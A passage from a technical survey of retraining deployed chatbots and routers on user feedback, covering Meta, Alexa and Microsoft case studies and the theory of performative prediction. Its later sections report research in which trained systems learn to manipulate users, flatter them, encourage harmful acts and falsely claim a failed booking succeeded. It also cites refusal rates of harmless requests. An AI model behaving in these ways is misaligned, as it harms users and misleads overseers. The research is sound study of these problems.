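*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a customer support system at Airbnb that reduced its retraining cycle from months to weeks. The system suggests replies to human support agents, who give feedback as they work. They choose between pairs of replies, say why they did or did not use a suggestion, judge whether the retrieved information was relevant, and report missing information. In a pilot with US agents, the helpfulness of the replies rose by 8.4% and the rate at which agents used them rose by 4.5%. The pilot changed the kind of feedback as well as its speed, so its results do not isolate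 the effect of faster retraining.

A round takes at least as long as its slowest step. In IterPO's experiments, four rounds took between 3 and 27 hours on two graphics processors, including the simulated conversations. With real users, collecting the conversations would probably take much longer than the training. Meta's A/B tests last seven days, so a round that includes one takes at least a week. Some rewards also arrive late. If a company rewards its support system when a customer has no further problem for two weeks, it must wait at least that long for a complete log.

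Shorter rounds give fresher data but less of it. If the support desk in the earlier example retrained after 100 conversations instead of 400, only ten would open with the question, and the standard error of the question's value would rise from 0.04 to about 0.09. Ten conversations would still be enough to tell 0.81 from 0.5, but not to detect an improvement of 0.05. Early rounds can therefore be shorter than later ones, because large errors are common early on.

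### Overoptimisation at Meta

Meta's version 12 shows overoptimisation in a live product. The reward model scored its replies higher than those of the previous version in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal traffic, that rate was 43.7%. In the A/B test, engagement breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. The previous version had raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%.

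Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable, and they have since limited how far the reward model may favour a new version. Later versions had positive results again, and version 14 gained 8.8% in breadth and 11.2% in depth. Each version is trained from Llama 3.1, so version 13 did not inherit version 12's weights. This may explain why Meta's models recovered more easily than Wolf and colleagues' policies, which kept training from earlier weights, although Meta also changed its annotation guidelines and data.

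Earlier versions show a milder form of the same problem. Before the public launch, each new version beat the last in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons according to human judges, but in 53.6% to 57.6% according to the reward model's scores. The scores overstated progress even in the successful rounds, so an operator who added up the gains they implied over many rounds would greatly overestimate the total improvement.

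### Forgetting

A policy that trains repeatedly on one kind of conversation can lose abilities it no longer practises. Nie and colleagues compared version 7 with Llama 3.1 on standard tests, with scores in percent:

| Ability tested | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Meta's version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6 | 79.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.5 | 84.8 |
| Basic programming (MBPP) | 86.0 | 66.6 |
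| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.1 | 92.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 68.0 | 50.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 46.7 | 39.3 |

Most scores fell by a few points, but basic programming and competition mathematics fell by 17 points or more, even though Meta had included Llama's original training data to protect these abilities. The losses do not seem to have grown with every round. Between versions 2 and 7, most scores held steady or rose, though programming on MBPP declined somewhat. This pattern would fit if each version starts again from Llama and loses about the same amount. A policy that continued from its own last version would not return to Llama each round.

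Performance within the product can also get worse from one version to the next. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 17.9% in version 4, rose to 22.2% in version 5, and then fell to 5.8% by version 8. On internal traffic, refusals of harmless requests peaked above 30% in versions 5 and 6 and ended at about 20%.

Meta had to measure these problems and change its data to correct them. Nie and colleagues describe the process as self-correcting, but a skill that nobody measures could keep declining.

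Failures that affect small groups of users are especially easy to miss in an average. Meta's model often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, and the reward model favoured these English replies. Meta collected examples of the failure and additional comparisons to correct the bias. On a set of difficult cases, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. Further retraining with the same biased reward model would probably have made the problem worse.

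Reward models, too, can lose accuracy on earlier data if they are trained only on the newest comparisons. Meta avoids this by training each new reward model on all the data collected so far.

### Loss of variety

Repeated optimisation also narrows the range of replies. In the table of compounding updates, reply A falls from 39% to 2% in three further rounds, so the next log contains little evidence about it. Wolf and colleagues found that entropy fell when they kept training the same policy, and they give this as one reason the policy's score did not recover.

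In a form of the problem more visible to users, Meta's model overused certain phrases. "OMG" appeared in 4.14% of replies, "LOL" in 3.3% and "mind blown" in 3.2%. Meta wrote a program that removes or reduces such phrases in the supervised training data and in the conversations used for reinforcement learning. This reduced repetitive phrases by 60% in live traffic. The program does not address the cause, however, since it can find only the phrases it was built to detect, and a model can repeat the same idea in different words.

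*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that in iterative RLHF, the two replies in each new comparison usually differ only because the policy samples at random. As the policy becomes more certain, the replies become more alike, and the reward model learns less from a judgement between them. Some methods counter this by adding a bonus for replies whose quality is uncertain.

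With such a bonus, a live product would send users the replies that its operator knows least about. The operator can avoid much of that risk by sending these replies to annotators first. Annotators can judge a single unusual reply, but they cannot show how a real conversation would continue after it, so a strategy whose benefits appear only several turns later still needs some exploration with users.

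## Limiting each update and deciding whether to deploy

Each round ends with a new policy and a decision about whether to deploy it. A higher average score is not enough to justify deployment, because the average can rise even when some requests go much worse. Suppose a voice assistant handles 40 million requests a week and satisfies the user 90% of the time for every intent (a type of request, such as setting an alarm). A new policy raises satisfaction to 91% for all intents except one, which makes up 1% of traffic. For that intent, the policy picks the wrong service, and satisfaction falls to 50%. The overall rate still rises to 90.6%, but users with that intent have 160,000 more failures a week.

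The policy stays the same until the next deployment, so it repeats any mistake for the whole round. Operators therefore limit how much one update can change the policy and check each new version before releasing it widely.

### Mixing the old router with the new one

Kachuee and colleagues limit the changes to Alexa's skill router by combining two models in a "hybrid policy". The replication model learns to copy the decisions in the log. The learning model trains on importance-weighted rewards and may decide differently. For each request, the router picks one model at random, with odds that depend on the intent.

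To set the odds, the engineers measure how often the learning model already agrees with the current policy. For intent $j$, with $\pi$ as the learning model and $\pi_0$ as the current policy, the agreement is

$$\kappa_j = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_0(a \mid s)\big|\Big]$$

Agreement is 1 minus the total variation distance described in the section on simulated users. If the current policy splits a request between two skills 80/20 and the learning model splits it 50/50, their agreement is 0.7.

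The operator then chooses a target agreement $\tilde\kappa$. The share of requests that goes to the replication model is

$$\rho_j = \frac{\tilde\kappa - \kappa_j}{1 - \kappa_j}$$

or zero if the learning model already meets the target. The formula follows from treating the replication model as a perfect copy. The mixture then agrees with the current policy at a rate of $\rho_j + (1-\rho_j)\kappa_j$, and setting this equal to the target gives $\rho_j$.

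If the learning model agrees 80% of the time and the target is 90%, the rate is $(0.9 - 0.8)/(1 - 0.8) = 0.5$. Half of the requests go to the replication model, which is assumed to always agree, and half go to the learning model, so the average agreement is 90%. With a target of 99%, the rate would be 0.95, and the learning model would handle only one request in 20. A real replication model sometimes disagrees, and if it agreed 98% of the time, the mixture in the first example would reach 89%.

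The engineers compute these rates in advance on held-out data and store one per intent. They can update the learning model daily and the replication model weekly. The replication model, which limits change in the router, changes slowly because new decisions enter it only after they have appeared in live traffic.

An agreement of 90% limits the average change for an intent, but it does not protect every request. It could mean that each request has a 10% chance of a new decision, or that an unusual phrasing used in 10% of requests always gets a new one. If that new decision is wrong, the feature would stop working for people who use that phrasing. Changes can also add up, so if each update may change 10% of the decisions for an intent, ten updates could in principle change them all.

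### Four weekly updates on Alexa

Kachuee and colleagues tested the hybrid policy on about 6 million customers, while an existing router served the control group. They deployed four new versions, one a week, and set the target agreement at 90% for every intent. Each version after the first trained on two weeks of data from customers who had the new router. The replication model, which copied the existing router, stayed fixed throughout.

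Before each deployment, an automated check estimated the new version's reward from the log. It also measured the version's agreement with the old router, its average importance weight and how often it departed from its own top choice. Experts had set limits on these measures, paying particular attention to the uses that matter most to the business. If a version broke a limit, the system would stop the deployment and flag it for a person to investigate. Otherwise, it deployed the version without a separate live test.

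| Version | Estimated reward | Agreement with the existing router | Decisions other than the top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.37% | 98.06% | 0.26% |
| 2 | 93.41% | 98.01% | 0.28% |
| 3 | 93.88% | 97.75% | 0.14% |
| 4 | 93.75% | 97.71% | 0.13% |

The measured reward generally improved over the four weeks, but it fell between the third and fourth versions, as the off-policy estimate had predicted. The system deployed the fourth version anyway because the fall was within the permitted tolerance. A tolerance keeps noise from blocking every release, but it can also let through a series of small declines. Ten falls of 0.13 points would add up to 1.3 points, and Kachuee and colleagues regard even a 1% improvement as significant in such a mature system. Comparing each new version with the best earlier version, as well as the previous one, would catch a slow decline.

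Estimated and measured rewards had a correlation of 0.89, but their absolute values differed, so the estimates were more useful for ranking versions than for predicting their exact reward. If the correlation comes from only the four weekly versions, one at least this strong would arise by chance about 11% of the time. All four versions also agreed with the existing router on about 98% of decisions, so most importance weights must have been close to 1, which makes off-policy evaluation easier. A policy that differed much more from the router would be harder to evaluate, as the misleading estimates for MILABOT's policies showed.

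The last column of the table shows that exploration fell by half, which leaves later rounds with less to learn from.

The same update improved the routing of some requests and worsened the routing of others. The new router correctly sent "what is the best seasoning for mahi-mahi" to a question-answering skill, where the existing router had sent it to shopping. But it sent "what is the best song in the world" to a music search, where the existing router had correctly chosen question answering. An average reward doesn't show these changes separately.

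User dissatisfaction also fell steadily in an earlier 49-day test, which updated the learning model seven times and the replication model twice. Technical problems disrupted the schedule, so the test is better evidence of whether the cycle can keep producing improvements than of how often to update.

### Building the limits into training

The hybrid policy applies its limit only after the learning model is trained. Kachuee and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, argue that this can waste the few changes the limit allows, because training does not favour the most valuable ones. They add that random mixing may be too coarse to protect small groups of requests, and that the operator has to maintain a second model.

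Their alternative puts the limits into the training objective. For each domain $k$, such as music or shopping, an expert sets a minimum and a maximum agreement with the current policy. With $\mathcal{R}$ as the agreement on a request and $w$ as its importance weight, training reduces

$$-r\,w + e^{u_k}\max(0,\ c_k^{\min} - \mathcal{R}) + e^{v_k}\max(0,\ \mathcal{R} - c_k^{\max})$$

A shopping request with an agreement of 0.95 falls 0.04 below a minimum of 0.99. If $u_k = 2$, the penalty is $0.04\,e^2 \approx 0.30$. The maximum penalises a policy that changes too little to learn anything new. In one set of limits, agreement must be at least 99% for shopping, home automation and notifications, between 90% and 97% for music, between 80% and 95% for general knowledge, and at least 98% for everything else.

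The difficulty lies in choosing $u_k$ and $v_k$. If they are too low, the policy breaks the limits, and if they are too high, it gives up reward for no benefit. Kachuee and Lee adjust them during training:

1. They copy the policy and take one training step on the copy with the current penalty weights.
2. They measure how far the copy breaks the limits on a new batch of requests.
3. They change the penalty weights in the direction that would have reduced those violations.
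4. They update the real policy with the new weights.

The paper compares this method with a constant penalty and with a "minimax" method that keeps raising the penalty while any violation remains. The data were 40 million logged requests in 27 domains. The table gives the reduction in violations relative to training without limits, averaged over domains.

| Method | Same limit for all domains | Stricter limits for critical domains | Critical limits and required exploration |
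|---|---|---|---|
| Constant penalty | 63.7% | 50.1% | 28.4% |
| Minimax | 63.3% | 37.9% | 61.5% |
| Kachuee and Lee's method | 75.9% | 60.6% | 78.2% |

The limits reduced estimated reward from 89.45% to 88.94% with either of the first two sets of limits, and to 88.41% when some domains had to explore. These off-policy estimates may overstate the reduction, because the unconstrained policy departs further from the log, where estimation errors can inflate its estimated reward more.

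Kachuee and Lee tested their method and the hybrid policy on live traffic in separate weeks. Each week, about 3 million customers received the new policy and 3 million kept the existing one. Both methods had a target agreement of 99%.

| | Change in reward | Agreement with the existing router |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid policy | −0.01% (not significant) | 98.13% |
| Limits in training | +0.19% (significant) | 99.11% |

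The constrained policy also broke the limits 38% less often. It changed fewer than 1% of decisions and still raised the reward, which supports the argument that training should take the limits into account. The evidence is indirect, because each method was compared with its own control group in a different week, and Kachuee and Lee do not report a direct test of the difference between the methods. The hybrid policy did better in its earlier test, but that test had a looser target and several rounds of updates.

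Building the limits into training took two to three times as much computation, and the method still depends on experts to divide requests into sensible domains. A limit on the "shopping" domain cannot protect one way of reordering groceries if it makes up only a tiny part of that domain.

### Checking failures that users have reported

When a business or customer reports that Alexa has started to mishandle a request, engineers first add a hand-written rule that stops the learned policy from handling such requests. The rule works quickly, but it covers more requests than necessary, and those requests no longer benefit from learning. Because the rule depends partly on the policy's output, a later policy update can make it out of date, and the old failure may return.

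In *Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems*, Ahuja, Kachuee and colleagues (2023) turn these reports into a permanent test. For each incident, they save examples of the bad decision and of the right one. Before every deployment, they run the new policy on these examples. The policy fails an example if it repeats a known bad decision or does not make a known good one.

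A failure matters only if the request would reach the policy rather than a hand-written rule. Let $C$ be the probability that the policy gets the example wrong and $Q$ the probability that the request reaches it. The probability that both happen is at least $C + Q - 1$, and the check blocks deployment if this lower bound exceeds a threshold. With $C = 0.99$ and $Q = 0.05$, the bound is 0.04, so the example is of little concern. With $Q = 0.8$, it is 0.79. When the check blocks deployment, engineers update the rule until the check passes.

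Ahuja and colleagues chose this lower bound to avoid unnecessary blocks, but it can miss real risks. If $C$ and $Q$ are both 0.5, the bound is 0, yet users could encounter the failure up to half the time. For a serious failure, an operator might prefer the upper bound, which is the smaller of $C$ and $Q$.

The same examples also help retrain the policy, so that engineers can remove the rules. Bad decisions receive the lowest possible reward and good ones the highest. Since there were only about 50 examples, drawn from 10 to 15 incidents, training repeated them with random noise added to the network's internal representation of each one. Without the noise, the fixes did not carry over well to held-out examples.

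Ahuja and colleagues report that retraining fixed 70% of the failing training examples and all of the held-out ones. The 70% may describe only ten examples, since the separate figures of 71.4% for bad decisions and 66.6% for good ones match five out of seven and two out of three. Because the held-out examples came from the same incidents as the training examples, the result is evidence that the method can fix known failures, but not that it prevents new ones.

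In a live test, the average reward was 87.80% with the fixes and 87.81% without them, a difference well within chance ($p = 0.4$). This rules out a large side effect, but the fixes could still have damaged another rare use, because such narrow failures barely change the average. The saved examples also need updating, since a decision that was wrong last year may be right after a skill changes.

### Meta's release tests and the failure of version 12

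Agreement with the old policy is a poor measure for Meta's character models, which write free text and rarely produce exactly the same reply twice. Meta uses a KL penalty during training and then tests each candidate before release. A candidate must pass automated safety checks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful replies. Nie and colleagues also compare the candidate's replies with the previous version's, using reward models and prompts kept out of training.

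The candidate then goes into an A/B test. Meta typically sends 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current version as a control, and compares engagement over seven days. The table covers all eight versions since the public launch. A win rate is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new version's reply above the old one's. "Internal traffic" means conversations with testers and annotators.

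| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Engagement breadth | Engagement depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.38% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.73% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.09% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.12% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
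| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.41% | +5.0% |

Version 12, the previous section's example of overoptimisation, had the highest win rate on user traffic. The 95% confidence interval for its fall in depth is about 0.2% to 5.6%, so the loss may have been small.

Several other offline measures gave no warning. The pairwise reward model rated version 12 higher in 66.8% of comparisons. Scores from the models that predict whether users will continue or give a thumbs up also rose up to version 12. These measures may have had the same errors. Only the win rate on internal traffic suggested that version 12 was worse.

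Nie and colleagues also describe a spike in emoji use in versions 11 and 12, which they reversed by changing the annotation guidelines and the training data. Their detailed results do not show this spike. The share of replies with an emoji was 22.7% in version 8, 10.3% in version 9, 20.2% in version 10, 15.9% in version 11 and 16.7% in version 12. The two accounts may be based on different prompts or different ways of counting emojis. Emoji use is therefore an uncertain explanation for the failure, even if it was a visible symptom.

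### How far Meta's threshold generalises

After version 12, Meta adopted a rule that the reward model's win rate should stay below 65%, ideally near 60%. Meta also treats a large gap between the win rates on user and internal traffic as a warning. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 followed the rule and that engagement recovered.

Their results only partly fit this account. Version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic, above the limit, and produced the largest gain in breadth. Version 11, released before the rule, had a win rate of 66.5% and the second-largest gain. If Meta had blocked every version above 65%, it would have avoided one bad release but also lost the two with the largest gains in breadth. Elsewhere, Nie and colleagues say the aim is to keep win rates below 70%, a limit that would have separated version 12 from the rest.

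Among the other seven versions, those with higher win rates on user traffic tended to gain more in breadth, with a correlation of about 0.85. A high win rate can mean that a version is much better or that it exploits the reward model's errors, and the win rate alone is not enough to tell which. Version 12 stands out more clearly in the gap between the two win rates, which was 27 points, compared with at most about 11 for any other version.

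But one failure is too little evidence to set a precise threshold. Of the three versions above 65%, one did badly. If those three were a random sample, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. None of the five versions below 65% had a significant fall in engagement, but their true failure rate could still be as high as 52%.

What a given win rate means also depends on the product. A new version would beat a poor predecessor more often than a good one, even without exploiting the reward model. A reward model with more training data could support a larger change, and retraining it changes what a 65% win rate means. Another operator could reasonably investigate unusually high win rates too, especially if a second set of prompts gives a different result, but would need to base the threshold on its own releases.

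### Deploying on estimates or on live tests

Amazon can deploy a new version of Alexa's router based on an off-policy estimate and measure its performance afterwards, whereas Meta tests a new version of its characters on some users before deciding whether to deploy it.

| | Off-policy estimate | Live test |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Little, once the log is complete | Seven days at Meta |
| Users exposed before the decision | None | 10% of traffic at Meta |
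| Replies missing from the log | No direct evidence | Observed if they occur during the test |
| What it can measure | Rewards recorded in the log | Any user behaviour the operator records |
| Main sources of error | Extreme weights and missing replies | Chance differences and a short test period |

Fast releases matter for safety as well as for commercial reasons. If a router updated weekly needed a week-long test before each release, every repair would reach most users a week later. But if an estimate replaces the test, users first encounter any fault after release, when it affects everyone. A seven-day test on 10% of traffic covers as many conversations as 0.7 days of full traffic. A faulty version that served everyone for a month would affect about 43 times as many.

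Neither live tests nor estimates are good at finding rare failures. A live test can compare each intent separately, but with 1,000 intents and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 would appear to change by chance. Engineers would have to repeat the test for those intents or examine their conversations. An estimate has the same problem and usually fewer effective samples.

Microsoft combined both methods in its customer support agent. *Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy that either answers a question directly or offers the user a choice of topics. A new version qualified for a live test only if its estimated reward was higher than the current version's and the estimate had low variance. Microsoft then used the live test to decide whether to release it. The estimate limited how many poor versions reached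 users, but it could use only cases in which both versions agreed on the topic the user clicked. The policy's training data also left out users who did not answer the survey about whether their problem was solved.

The live tests recorded effects outside the main reward. In one test, Microsoft trained the policy to solve more problems and send fewer users to a human agent. The share of survey answers that reported a solved problem rose by 4.66%, and transfers to human agents fell by 2.29%. But "self-help success", which counts sessions with an answer, no transfer and no complaint, fell by 1.72%, a decline that an operator tracking only the two measures in the reward would have missed.

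Live tests can also provide data for better estimates. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses data from past A/B tests to decide whether an adaptive policy is worth deploying and which candidate to start with. Random assignment gives this data wide coverage of the options tested. The paper still recommends further live experiments to check how reliable these decisions are in complex products.

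Some harms appear in neither the estimated reward nor the results of a live test. A user who believes a false answer may report that the problem is solved. A person who enjoys flattery may return more often, a possibility OpenAI had to consider when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Conversation length can also be misleading. In MILABOT's first live test, Serban and colleagues found that the policy-gradient system had the longest conversations, at 37.5 turns on average, but also slightly more negative user messages than the Q-learning system. The difference in negative messages may be due to chance, but an operator who measured only length would not have looked for it. Finding such harms requires reading conversations, checking facts and asking users again later.

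A test result may also stop holding if the policy keeps learning after the test. A second Microsoft system suggested help topics when a user opened the support agent from the Windows settings, and it recalculated its statistics every four hours. In an A/B test, it increased engagement and self-help success compared with topics chosen by human editors, so Microsoft released it to all but a small share of users. Sajeev and colleagues kept those users on the editors' version so they could continue comparing the two. Over time, the learned system's gains shrank, and it began to solve fewer problems than the editors' version.

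Microsoft changed how the system combined clicks with survey answers and tested it again. The rate of solved problems rose by 1.13% in the A/B test, but the increase was not statistically significant. After release, Microsoft again kept a small comparison group. Over several weeks, the rate of solved problems was 2.36% higher than with the editors' version, and transfers to human agents were 4.09% lower. Both differences were statistically significant.

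## When the system influences the people it learns from

The methods described so far assume that earlier policies don't change how users respond to a given reply, but users adapt to the system. If a support desk handles short phrases better than full sentences, its customers learn to write short phrases. If a companion app praises every idea, some of its users may come to expect praise and give a thumbs down to a later version that disagrees with them. The next version then learns from the logs of these changed users.

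Importance weights rest on the same assumption, so they cannot correct for this.

### When repeated retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed the standard theory of this loop. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on the outcome, which seems to confirm the prediction.

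Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear after the operator deploys it. Each round of retraining finds the model with the lowest loss $\ell$ on the data that the last model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

Three quantities determine whether the theory can guarantee that this process settles down:

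- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the model changes: $W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta - \theta'\|$. Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness $L$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as either the data or the parameters change.
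- The strong convexity $m$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If $m$ is above zero, the loss has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point.

Changing the deployed model by one unit moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, which changes the gradient by at most $\varepsilon L$. Because the gradient rises by at least $m$ per unit, the minimum of the loss moves by at most $\varepsilon L/m$. If this ratio, the contraction factor, is below 1, every round brings the model closer to a single stable point, where retraining returns the same model.

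With a smoothness of 2, a convexity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.3, each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most 0.6. After five rounds, that distance is at most 8% of what it was at the start. With a sensitivity of 0.6, the factor is 1.2, and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

An invented example has exactly these values. Let $\theta$ be how much a chatbot flatters its users and $z$ their taste for flattery, and let their satisfaction be $2z\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$. The loss is minus the satisfaction, and the best level of flattery for a given taste is $2z$. Users start with a taste of 0.1, and each unit of flattery they receive raises it by $\varepsilon$. Retraining then gives $\theta_{t+1} = 0.2 + 2\varepsilon\,\theta_t$. Starting from a chatbot that does not flatter, the level changes as follows:

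| Round | Flattery at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | Flattery at $\varepsilon = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.19 |

Flattery settles at 0.5 at the lower sensitivity, but at the higher one it grows until something outside the formula stops it, such as a limit on how flattering a reply can be.

Retraining can also alternate between models without settling on one. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so each new model predicts the opposite of the last. They show that retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions does not hold, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes that the guarantee then no longer holds.

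The condition is stricter when the operator has a limited log instead of the full distribution. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for that case requires the factor to be below one half, so the sensitivity in the example must be under 0.25. The number of samples it requires also grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

Retraining is more stable when the model influences only part of the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) multiplies the contraction factor by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ measures how much of the setting does not respond to the model. If half of the setting does not respond, the factor of 1.2 falls to 0.6. This suggests that feedback from people who do not use the product could stabilise retraining as well as improve its quality.

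### Why a stable model need not be a good one

At the stable point in the flattery example, users report a satisfaction of 0.125, and retraining no longer changes the chatbot because it suits users whose tastes it has changed. By their original taste of 0.1, the same chatbot would score $0.2 \times 0.5 - 0.125 = -0.025$, which is worse than a chatbot that never flatters.

The stable point doesn't maximize the company's metric either. If the company accounted for its own influence, it would calculate satisfaction as $2(0.1 + 0.3\theta)\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 = 0.2\theta + 0.1\theta^2$. This rises with every increase in flattery, so the system that scores best is the one that changes its users most. At a flattery level of 1, users would report satisfaction of 0.3, while their original taste would give −0.3.

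Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when influence is weak. The distance between them is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/m$, where $L_z$ is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data. In the example, this bound is 1.2. If flattery can only range from 0 to 1, two models can never be more than 1 apart, so the bound doesn't narrow the possibilities.

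Neural networks do not satisfy the theory's conditions. Their loss is not strongly convex, because a network computes the same function if two of its hidden units swap places, so equally good settings of the weights can lie far apart, usually with worse ones between them. The sensitivity can also be high, because a small change in the weights can change which reply scores highest and so what users read. A quadratic penalty on the parameters would make a convex loss strongly convex, but a mild penalty does not make a network's loss convex. Retraining a language model may still converge, but the theory does not guarantee it, so the operator has to measure whether the changes from round to round are getting smaller.

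### What changes when replies have consequences

Deploying a dialogue policy can change both what users reward and how they respond. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to cover both changes. The paper defines a policy as stable if, in the environment that results from deploying it, no other policy would get more reward.

One of their examples fits a support desk, if we read its two actions as asking a clarifying question and answering directly. Suppose a share $\theta$ of replies are questions, and the reward is $0.5 - 0.2\theta$ for a question and $0.5 + 0.2\theta$ for a direct answer. Frequent questions annoy customers, but they also teach customers to describe their problems fully, so direct answers work better.

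Always answering directly earns 0.5 and is stable. Asking a question a quarter of the time earns $0.25 \times 0.45 + 0.75 \times 0.55 = 0.525$. But in the log from this better policy, questions earn 0.45 and answers earn 0.55, with no record that the questions made the answers work better. The next round of training therefore drops the questions, and the reward returns to 0.5.

Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if training includes a sufficiently strong penalty on the squared expected number of visits to each combination of state and action. With $S$ states, a discount of $\gamma$, and sensitivities $\varepsilon_r$ for rewards and $\varepsilon_p$ for responses, the penalty's weight must exceed

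$$\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

With just two states, a discount of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, this is about 41,000. If each reward is at most 1, the discounted return is at most 10, so the policy would almost ignore the reward and mostly spread its visits evenly. Retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty, but the proof does not cover that case.

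Users may also take time to adapt. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024), which gives chatbot users as an example, models an environment that depends on its own past as well as on the current policy. One of its methods deploys the same policy several times before retraining. If chatbot users adapt slowly, a seven-day test mostly measures people who are still used to the old version.

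*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the optimal policy, whereas earlier methods settle for stable ones. The optimal policy would bring back the useful questions on the support desk, but in the flattery example it would produce the most flattering chatbot allowed. Whether an operator should want it therefore depends on whether the reward still measures something good after users have changed.

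### When changing the user raises the return

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study settings in which a system can change how a person judges its actions. In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which has a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further exposure at 100. If doing nothing earns 0, influencing Bob brings a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. Any system that maximises the sum over three or more steps will therefore influence him.

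With a discount $\gamma$ and no time limit, the total is $-100 + 100\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is positive whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. The support desk example uses 0.9. The learner only has to try the influencing reply often enough to find that high returns follow, so this can happen without anyone intending it and without the learner having a concept of manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a person can change in one way and cannot change back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the highest average possible without it, changing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon (the number of future steps that training takes into account).

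This seems to be a reason to use short horizons, although they also leave out delayed harm. A system trained only on the next response cannot learn a manipulation that takes five turns, and its training does not reward accepting a loss now for a gain later. But clickbait gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust afterwards, so it is optimal only over a short horizon. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

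### Short-sighted training that looks ahead anyway

Setting the discount factor to 0 does not always make a system short-sighted. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests this with an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now but lowers the next step's reward by one point. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should therefore defect, even though constant defection earns −0.5 per step and constant cooperation earns 0.

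Ordinary training with REINFORCE and a discount of 0 produced agents that defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, which trained several agents at once and repeatedly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many of the resulting agents cooperated, especially when the population was large. The outer loop did not change the reward or the discount, but agents that had given up immediate reward for more reward later scored better at selection time and survived.

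Q-learning with a discount of 0 failed even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so it mostly compared cooperating after cooperation (0) with defecting after defection (−0.5), which made it overrate cooperation. A chatbot's log could contain the same correlation between current and past actions, because a version that flatters mostly talks to users it has already flattered.

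Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender whose choices changed both readers' interests and which readers came back. Over 20 runs, the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on a weak system could miss the effect in a stronger one.

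Choosing which version to release can act as an outer loop. Meta trains its character models on one reply at a time but judges each version by a week of engagement. A version that makes people more dependent on the characters could do well in that test, although nothing in its training rewarded dependence. With one candidate a month, the selection is far weaker than in the simulations, but it would get stronger if an operator tested dozens of candidates and kept the one with the highest engagement.

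### Training on feedback from users who can be manipulated

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the cycle of deploying, logging and retraining in four settings, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained the next version on the best and worst conversations using KTO, which learns from replies labelled good or bad.

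| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Bookings | The booking tool fails, which the user cannot see | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
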